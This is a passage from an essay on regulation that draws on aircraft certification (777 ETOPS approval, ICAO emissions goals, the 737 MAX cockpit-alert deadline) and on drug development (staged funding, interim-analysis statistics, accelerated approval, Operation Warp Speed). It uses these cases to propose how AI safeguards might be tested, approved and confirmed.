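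Approval therefore depended on an engineering argument that the tests would expose the causes of shutdowns, rather than on a measured shutdown rate. The FAA supported this argument with past programmes, in which aircraft with few design problems in testing generally had few in service. Although this was a forecast, it concerned a finished design that engineers could take apart.

### How the 777 forecast turned out

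The FAA approved the first version of the 777 in May 1995, a few days before it entered service, and versions with engines from two other makers in October 1996. In the Federal Register (2003), the agency reviewed the records of the 777 and the 737 Next Generation, a smaller aircraft that went through a similar process without the 1,000-flight test.

| Aircraft and engine maker | Peak shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Limit for the approval sought |
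|---|---|---|
| 777, Pratt & Whitney | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 777, Rolls-Royce | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 777, General Electric | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 737 Next Generation, CFM | 0.085 | 0.05 |

None of the three versions of the 777 had a shutdown in its first year of service, and only one later exceeded the limit, slightly and for a month. So the forecast that the aircraft would be reliable enough was essentially right. But the FAA had also predicted that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes" of shutdowns, and they missed significant design problems that appeared on every engine type after approval, including cracked gearbox housings and a failed main bearing. Fewer than half of the 24 incidents the FAA listed led to an in-flight shutdown, and the agency acknowledged that the rates would have been much higher if all of them had.

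The most useful finding was that the manufacturers had noticed worn or damaged parts when they took the test engines apart, but classed them as minor deviations. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failures, and from 2003 it required the manufacturer to analyse every abnormality that might shut down an engine.

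The FAA also changed the flight test. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more, although the purpose was to approve the aircraft for long flights. The FAA dropped the fixed number of flights and instead required testing on long flights, in bad weather and during diversions on one engine. It now described the test as a demonstration of capability, since 1,000 flights could not demonstrate reliability.

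The new 737 shows that a short, clean record can mislead. Because of Boeing's testing and the good record of earlier 737s, the FAA had agreed to consider the plane for 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine-hours. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 with no shutdowns. The first came on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. The clean record was weak evidence, since an engine with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours has a 28 percent chance of running 15,000 hours without one. The FAA withheld approval until the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

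Small samples can also make an engine look less reliable than it is. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the 180-minute limit, but it had only two shutdowns in its first two years. A single shutdown produces that rate in a fleet that has flown about 7,000 engine-hours.

Airlines were also adding 737s so quickly that new problems appeared faster than engineers could correct the known ones, while the 777 fleet was small enough to manage. This contrast is a strong argument for releasing AI models in stages, since a developer that gives a model to hundreds of millions of people at once may learn about its faults too late to limit the harm.

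If a serious problem emerged after approval, the FAA could issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that either required a repair before further ETOPS flights or withdrew the ETOPS approval. An aircraft that lost this approval could still fly routes near airports, so the FAA could act on moderate evidence without grounding the whole fleet. Airlines also had less reason to fight such an order than a total ban.

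Regulators have since extended the method. A 2000 FAA policy, *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)*, allowed the 777 to go slightly beyond 180 minutes in limited circumstances, and the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned the policy into regulation. By December 2011, when the FAA approved some 777s for up to 330 minutes, Boeing's twin-engine jets had flown more than 7 million ETOPS flights, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011). Experience remains the standard route to approval, for which the FAA's *Appendix K* still requires 250,000 engine-hours. Experience with another aircraft counts only if a significant share of the total comes from the new one.

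### Goals for the best aircraft, standards for all of them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, separates its forecasts from its rules more strictly. Independent experts predict what the best new technology could achieve in 10 and 20 years. ICAO publishes these predictions as goals, but bases its binding standards only on technology that already works.

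Aviation uses a scale of technology readiness to separate predicted from demonstrated performance. At level 8, a technology has qualified for flight and is ready to enter service. Newton (2007), in *Long Term Technology Goals for CAEP/7*, explains that ICAO may base a standard only on technology at that level. Ten-year goals draw on technologies at level 6 or 7, which engineers have demonstrated but not yet qualified, and 20-year goals draw on those at levels 2 to 5.

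The first goals concerned nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air around airports. Experts thought that by 2016 the best engines could emit 45 percent less than the existing standard allowed (±2.5 percentage points), and 60 percent less by 2026 (±5 points). They put the chance of reaching the middle of each band at 50 percent. ICAO's *Goals and Standards* (2009) warns that goals are not projections. A goal counts as met once a single manufacturer reaches it, so it predicts little about the engines that most airlines will buy.

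Engines met both goals early. Cumpsty, Mavris and Kirby (2019), in *Aviation and the Environment*, report that engines had already met even the 2026 goal, but only in versions running below their designed power. Such engines are heavy for their thrust and burn too much fuel to compete. More powerful versions from the same families mostly did much worse. The experts therefore proposed that the next goal should count as met only when the 50th compliant engine enters service. A goal such as OpenAI's automated research intern needs a similar condition, stating how widely researchers must use the system before the goal counts as met.

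Separating the forecast from the rule also let the experts give unwelcome answers. ICAO aspired to improve fuel efficiency by 2 percent a year, which would cut fuel use per unit of traffic by a third over 20 years. The experts expected new technology to deliver at most about 1.3 percent a year, or 23 percent in total, and had become less optimistic since their 2010 review. They refused to set any goal for fine particles, or a 2037 goal for nitrogen oxides, because they lacked the evidence.

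The experts weren't entirely independent of manufacturers, however. Fuel consumption is a trade secret, and they adopted the industry's own estimates of how likely it was to use each technology. Outside forecasters of AI depend on developers in much the same way.

The binding rules are much less ambitious than the experts' 2019 goals. In March 2026 ICAO tightened its carbon dioxide standard, as ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards* announced. The two can be compared directly because the experts expressed their goals relative to the previous limit for new designs.

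| Aircraft or rule | Single-aisle aircraft | Twin-aisle aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reference aircraft, 2017 | 4 percent below the old limit | 4 percent below |
| Expert goal for 2027 | 14 percent below | 12 percent below |
| Expert goal for 2037 | 24 percent below | 21 percent below |
| Standard for new designs from 2031 | 10 percent below | 10 percent below |
| Standard for new deliveries of existing designs from 2035 | Equal to the old limit | 2 percent below |

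The reference aircraft were based on the Airbus A320neo and A350-900. Aircraft as efficient as those of 2017 would therefore pass the rule for existing designs in 2035. The rule for new designs requires less efficiency in 2031 than the experts thought the best aircraft could achieve in 2027.

Environmental groups have long complained that ICAO's CO2 standard for new aircraft lags behind the technology. Transport & Environment's *Rejecting ICAO CO2 standard* called the original 2016 standard too late and too weak to change what Airbus and Boeing planned to build. ICCT's *Aircraft efficiency improvements have stalled, stronger standards needed* (2025) estimated that the requirement due in 2028 was about a decade behind the best technology, and proposed one 15 percent stricter. According to ICCT figures in GreenAir News, the average new aircraft already beat the 2028 requirement by 8 percent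 by 2024.

The critics are right that the standard follows the industry. ICAO itself describes the purpose of standards as preventing backsliding. Following the industry also avoids California's mistake of ordering carmakers to sell a product that didn't yet work. It is less clear that a tougher standard would have produced better aircraft. ICCT blames the stalled progress mainly on a shortage of new designs, and in early 2025 manufacturers had committed to no new designs before 2035 except the 777X. The 2031 standard may therefore apply to very few designs in its first few years.

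For AI, a standard of this kind could require every developer to adopt safeguards that several already use. This would raise the minimum level of safety at low cost, without anyone having to predict an invention. It would not be enough if a model needed a safeguard that nobody had built, and in that case a regulator could not wait for the industry to develop one.

### A fixed deadline and two late aircraft

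In December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its cockpit alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 was the only current Boeing airliner without such a system.

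The law let Boeing finish the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, with the older cockpit if the FAA certified them within two years, but neither was ready in time. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX cockpits worked alike, and suggested that it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people who died in the crashes opposed an exemption.

A few days before the deadline, Congress voted to exempt aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In exchange, it required a further check on the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAX aircraft must have both improvements starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and airlines must add them to existing MAX aircraft within three years of that certification.

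Certification took much longer than a short extension would have covered. The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 (FAA, 2026), more than three and a half years after the original deadline and nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the aircraft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). The FAA required changes including updates to the alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (CAPA, *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7*, 2026). The MAX 10 followed in October (Haynes, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, 2026). Werner expects the first delivery, to the Canadian airline WestJet, in 2027 (*FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, 2026).

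Customers had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, according to Boeing figures cited in Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. A legislature will find it hard to enforce a deadline that threatens a product with this many orders, especially if the date was a guess about the company's schedule. Drug regulators face similar pressure when patients are waiting for a treatment. With the MAX 10, however, Congress relaxed only the deadline, and the FAA kept demanding changes for years.

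The exemption was partly a concession, but it also extended the requirements to MAX aircraft already in service. The original rule applied only to newly certified aircraft. The new rule's weakness is that it ties improvements to the in-service aircraft to the certification of a different model, the MAX 10. Because the MAX 10 was late, airlines now have until October 2029 to make the modifications.

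A deadline should therefore depend on the event that creates the danger. For an AI safeguard, that might be the training or internal use of a more capable model. If a law set a calendar date instead, it could specify what the developer must do if the safeguard is late, such as keep the model out of use. The delay to the MAX 7 and MAX 10 exposed no passengers to those aircraft, because none could fly on them until the FAA was satisfied.

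### What an AI regulator could borrow

Aviation rules require a demonstration from the company seeking permission. By the same principle, an AI developer should demonstrate that its safeguards work before it deploys a model. Regulators need not wait for proof of the danger, because forecasts of dangerous capabilities can still set the schedule for building safeguards, just as ICAO's goals guide research without entitling any aircraft to fly.

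Strong testing can also replace some experience, and AI developers have an advantage here because they can test a safeguard hundreds of thousands of times for far less than a flight programme costs. If 300,000 attempts to get past a classifier all failed, the same formula would put its failure rate below 1 in 100,000. However, that figure would apply only to attempts like those in the test. Unlike an engine, a classifier faces attackers who search for its weak points, and one successful method may work every time. The 777's other requirements would help more, especially the duty to investigate small anomalies and the continued testing after release.

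The FAA could also count engine failures, because crews notice when an engine stops and airlines know how many hours their engines have run. By contrast, a person who gets help with a weapon from an AI model has strong reason to hide it, so the number of reported incidents may be low only because others went undetected.

Aircraft designs change slowly, and the FAA requires new evidence when a design changes. For more powerful versions of the 777's engines, it accepted the original endurance tests along with smaller tests of the changes. An AI developer may alter a model's instructions, tools or training every few weeks. A regulator could still approve a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and require the developer to repeat the relevant tests whenever any of these changed.

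Approval of an AI model can be as easy to narrow as ETOPS approval was, as long as the model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer could cut off the model's internet access, or restrict biology questions to trusted users, and leave everything else running.

An uncertified airliner mainly endangers its test crew and the people beneath it, but an AI model can cause harm outside the company developing it before that company applies to release it, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Aviation regulators make their main decision just before commercial service, which would be too late for AI. An AI regulator would need to require separate permissions for training a model, testing it with access to outside systems, and using it inside the company.

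## How drug development commits money and approval in stages

About 93 percent of the drug projects that reach human testing fail, so drug companies pay for one stage at a time and revise their forecasts after each. Regulators sometimes work in stages too, approving a drug on early evidence and requiring better evidence later.

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 projects from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

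| Stage | Main purpose | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety, usually in fewer than 100 people | 47.3 percent |
| Phase II | Look for early signs that the drug works, in dozens to hundreds of people | 28.0 percent |
| Phase III | Confirm safety and benefit in hundreds to thousands of people | 55.0 percent |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether the company may sell the drug | 91.8 percent |

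Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7 percent chance of approval, down from 10.4 percent in a similar analysis published in 2014. Part of the decline may be healthy, because companies increasingly look for signs of benefit in Phase I and so abandon weak drugs before the expensive trials. But the success rate in Phase III has also fallen, and failures in that phase cost the most.

### Paying for one stage at a time

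*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a successful drug costs $172.7 million in cash. Including the cost of failed drugs raises the estimate to $515.8 million, and also including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million.

A rough example combines their costs with Chancellor's success rates. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion when approved. The company pays for each stage at its start, and approval comes just over seven years after Phase I begins. Investors could earn 11 percent a year elsewhere, so $1.11 a year from now is worth $1 today.

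| Stage | Cost if it goes ahead | Chance of reaching it | Expected cost in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $7.1 million | 100 percent | $7.1 million |
| Phase II | $21.0 million | 47 percent | $8.6 million |
| Phase III | $89.3 million | 13 percent | $8.1 million |
| Regulatory review | $2.6 million | 7 percent | $0.1 million |

The expected costs come to about $24 million. A 6.7 percent chance of $1 billion in seven years is worth about $32 million today, so starting Phase I is worth about $8 million. If the company had to commit at the start to funding every stage regardless of results, the costs would be about $88 million in today's money and the project would lose about $56 million on average. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the $64 million difference comes entirely from being able to stop after poor results.

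Analysts call this calculation risk-adjusted net present value. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy* (2026), which applies it to a possible treatment for multiple sclerosis, gives the formula

rNPV = Σ CF(t) / (1 + r)^(t/12),

where CF(t) is the expected net cash flow in month t and r is the annual discount rate.

The project's value changes sharply as results arrive. In the example, it is about $36 million after the drug passes Phase I and $260 million after it passes Phase II. But suppose a rival launches a better drug during Phase II, and the company cuts its estimate of the drug's value at approval from $1 billion to $200 million. The expected return is then about $70 million and the remaining cost about $90 million, so the company should stop even though the drug has passed every test so far. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and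 Pharmaceuticals* recommends real options analysis for such projects because the method puts a value on the freedom to continue, delay or abandon them.

In the same way, an AI developer could fund a safeguard that takes a long time to build, starting with a design and a prototype. Working in stages saves money on projects that fail but delays the ones that succeed, and a safeguard fails at its main purpose if it arrives after the dangerous model.

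### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers running a long trial want to know early if the drug works, so that patients in the comparison group can have it. They therefore analyse the data before the trial ends, which is called an interim analysis. The usual standard for a positive result allows a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference between two equally good treatments. Each extra analysis at this standard raises that chance.

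Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated looks at a trial's data raise the chance of a false positive. If each look uses the 5 percent standard, the overall chance is 8 percent with two looks, 14 percent with five and 19 percent with ten. Ten unrelated tests would give 40 percent, but each look at a trial includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

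Researchers at the time mostly ignored the problem. In the survey that Pocock describes, 33 of 40 cancer trials had some form of interim analysis, while 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. One remedy, now known as the Pocock rule, is to apply the same stricter standard at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming rule instead sets a very strict standard at first and relaxes it as data accumulate. For look k out of K equally spaced looks, the result must exceed

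z(k) = c × √(K/k),

where z is the measured difference divided by its standard error, and c is a constant that keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. With three looks, c is about 2.00, so the bar falls from 3.47 to 2.45 and then to 2.00.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, compares the two rules for a trial with three looks at the data and a 2.5 percent overall chance of wrongly concluding that the new drug is better. If the drug has the benefit the trial was designed to find, the trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

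| | First look | Second look | Final look |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value needed, O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0.0225 |
| p-value needed, Pocock | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Chance of success at this look if the drug works, O'Brien-Fleming | 6 percent | 53 percent | 31 percent |
| Chance of success at this look if the drug works, Pocock | 39 percent | 34 percent | 17 percent |

(A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the drug has no effect.)

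Trials using the Pocock rule find effective drugs sooner, but those that run to the end need 15 percent more patients than a trial with a single analysis. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the increase is less than 2 percent. Its strict threshold at early analyses also guards against overestimating a drug's effect, because trials that stop early often do so after unusually good results that are partly due to chance. In the chapter's simulation of trials with ten analyses under the Pocock rule, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that found a significant benefit was 0.53.

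*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (2023) describes more flexible modern designs. Researchers decide beforehand how quickly to use up the permitted false-positive rate as data arrive, but don't have to fix the exact date of every interim analysis.

### Who sees the interim results

In many large trials, an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians sees the interim comparison and recommends whether to continue. The company paying for the trial does not see the comparison. A company that saw it might change what the trial measured if its drug was slightly behind, or promote the drug too soon if it was ahead. Pocock also warned that investigators who see an interesting but inconclusive difference may behave differently afterwards. A doctor might, for example, stop enrolling patients who could end up on the treatment that seems worse.

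AI developers can't be kept from seeing their own models in this way, since they train and use them. But an outside evaluator could keep a set of test questions secret and report only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. The developer then couldn't train the model on the questions or stop testing when the results suited it. The evaluators Anthropic has allowed to embed within the company would be well placed to do this.

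### Which error to guard against in AI tests

Repeated tests of AI models also produce false alarms. If a dangerous-capability test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, a developer that tests ten of them has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A drug statistician would instinctively demand stronger evidence each time.

That would often be a mistake. Suppose the same test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and its measurement errors follow a bell curve. If the developer raised the bar to the O'Brien-Fleming level for the first of three looks, the test would catch only about 16 percent. Drug regulators accept a strict bar because a false positive could put a useless drug on the market for years, while the trial continues after a false negative. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the false negative is probably the worse error.

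The drug method is more useful when applied to the decision that a model is safe. A developer under commercial pressure may rerun a test, with small changes, until the model passes. If each run misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and the errors are independent, such a model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Similar tests share some errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer would still have an incentive to keep testing. Developers should therefore state in advance how many times they will test a model and what result would clear it, and count every attempt.

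Drug trials offer a precedent for treating the two errors differently. Monitoring boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit.

### Approval before proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases in 1992, after patients had called for more flexible standards. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

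Some important cancer drugs reached patients early this way, including pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer. But *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) recounts common criticisms that companies finish their confirmatory trials late, that some of those trials measure only another surrogate, and that drugs stay on the market too long after failing them.

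The numbers support at least the complaints about delay. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) counted 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 of which had passed their deadline. By August 2025, 31 uses of cancer drugs approved through the programme had been withdrawn. For the 23 approvals based on trials with no comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in one case.

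*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to regular approval by August 2024. Comparing these with the 31 withdrawals suggests that roughly a quarter of the resolved cases ended in withdrawal, though the two counts have different cut-off dates. That error rate may be acceptable for people with a fatal disease and no good treatment, but it would be less acceptable if many of the 102 uses were confirmed only by another surrogate endpoint.

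The same study found that drugs with weak benefits or safety concerns took longer to win regular approval, while those with large benefits in their confirmatory trials won it faster. Delay was therefore a warning sign about a drug, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as one when an AI company keeps postponing an outside test of its safeguards.

### Aducanumab and the 2022 reform

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab illustrates problems with both interim analysis and surrogate measures. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two Phase III trials of identical design because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. The FDA's outside advisers strongly rejected the evidence in November 2020.

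The agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers think help cause the disease. Three advisers resigned in protest. Biogen had nearly nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, but Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

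The surrogate may not have been the main problem. Lecanemab, a similar drug, received accelerated approval in January 2023 based on the same surrogate. Its large trial had already finished and shown a modest slowing of decline, so the FDA could convert this to full approval only six months later.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The law also requires progress reports about every six months and speeds up the process for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally want the trial to have a realistic completion date and to have begun enrolling patients. The timing matters because a company has the strongest reason to start a trial while it is still waiting for permission to sell the drug. Recruitment also gets harder after approval, since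 patients can then get the drug without risking assignment to the comparison group.

Most tests of dangerous AI capabilities are surrogates too, and a surrogate that predicts one danger well may predict another poorly. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* (2024) found that each surrogate used in accelerated approvals covered an average of 5.4 diseases in cancer but only 1.1 in other fields. Researchers outside cancer have mostly had to establish a new surrogate for each disease, and AI testers should probably expect to need a new one for each danger.

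A regulator that lets a company release a model on surrogate evidence could require the company to start a better study first, with a deadline and a stated consequence for missing it. Precautions need a similar follow-up. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards in 2025 without establishing whether their models had crossed a biological threshold, and a duty to confirm would have required them to keep investigating. The deadlines would have to be far shorter than in medicine, because a five-year wait would outlast many generations of models.

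### Making vaccines before knowing whether they worked

Companies normally develop vaccines one phase at a time because each phase costs more than the last and shows whether the next is worth paying for. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop COVID-19 vaccines much faster. The programme supported six candidates and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the congressional watchdog GAO. Companies combined or overlapped trial phases and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

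The six candidates used three technologies, two of which had never produced a licensed vaccine. Spreading candidates across technologies raises the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose that each technology has a 60 percent chance of working against the virus, and that a candidate using a working technology succeeds two times in three. Six candidates that share one technology have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine. With two candidates on each of three technologies, the chance is about 90 percent. An AI company has the same reason to fund safeguards that would fail from different causes.

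Early manufacturing makes sense if the time it saves is valuable enough. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, C the cost of doses that would be useless if it fails, m the number of months saved, and B the benefit of having those doses a month sooner. Making them early is worthwhile if

p × m × B > (1 − p) × C.

If a candidate has a 40 percent chance of success, and making $1 billion of doses early would save three months, the early production is worthwhile only if B, the benefit of each month saved, exceeds $500 million. In 2020 B was surely far higher. The United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths by early February 2021, and one relief law in March 2020 had provided more than $2 trillion, over 150 times what Warp Speed had committed by December. The calculation applies the general cost rule for false alarms and misses, and the government knowingly accepted a high chance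 that the doses would be wasted.

Two vaccines with about 95 percent efficacy, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna, received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Early manufacturing was only part of the reason for this speed. The new vaccine technologies were also quick to adapt, and trial participants caught the virus fast enough to give early results. Pfizer also paid for its own development and relied on the government mainly as a guaranteed buyer. The programme missed its target as well. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

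Some of the spending was wasted, but the total is hard to calculate. Janssen's vaccine received authorisation in February 2021, but Novavax's did not until July 2022, by which time most Americans who wanted a vaccine had received one. The United States pledged a little over $3 billion for candidates from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK that it never authorised. The amount wasted may be smaller, because the government did not necessarily pay the full sum and sent some AstraZeneca doses abroad. A congressional investigation later found that quality failures at Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, had wasted nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. Those losses came from poor manufacturing rather than from betting on vaccines that failed, though hurried production may have made them more likely.

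Most of the extra risks Warp Speed took were financial. Every company still collected initial safety data from a small group before starting a large trial, and the two authorisations in December followed about two months of monitoring after vaccination.

### Where AI differs from medicine

Drug regulators can rely on controlled trials that assign treatment at random. AI researchers can run such trials with novices on harmless laboratory tasks, but they cannot use them to measure how often a model causes a catastrophe. Even a good trial of novices would not show what a skilled and determined group could do.

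The FDA can also legally keep an unapproved drug off the market, so a company that wants to sell one must produce the evidence. Without that power, a duty to confirm would depend on the company's goodwill. But the record of late trials shows that legal power is not enough if the regulator is slow to use it. An AI agency would need the authority to restrict a model as soon as a deadline passed, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

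The most important difference is speed. Unlike a drug in Phase II, which doesn't help its makers finish Phase III, an AI model can help build its successor while testers are still examining it. AI has so far done little to speed up drug development across the industry. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development times had grown to match their longest in a decade. In a small sample, drugs developed with AI at small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I, well above comparable projects, but did no better in Phase II.

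Drug regulators can require another trial knowing that the drug will be much the same when the results arrive. But if an AI regulator lets a company use a model for research during the confirmatory study, the company may have used it to build a more dangerous model by the time the study ends, and the results, even if accurate, would cover only the earlier model.
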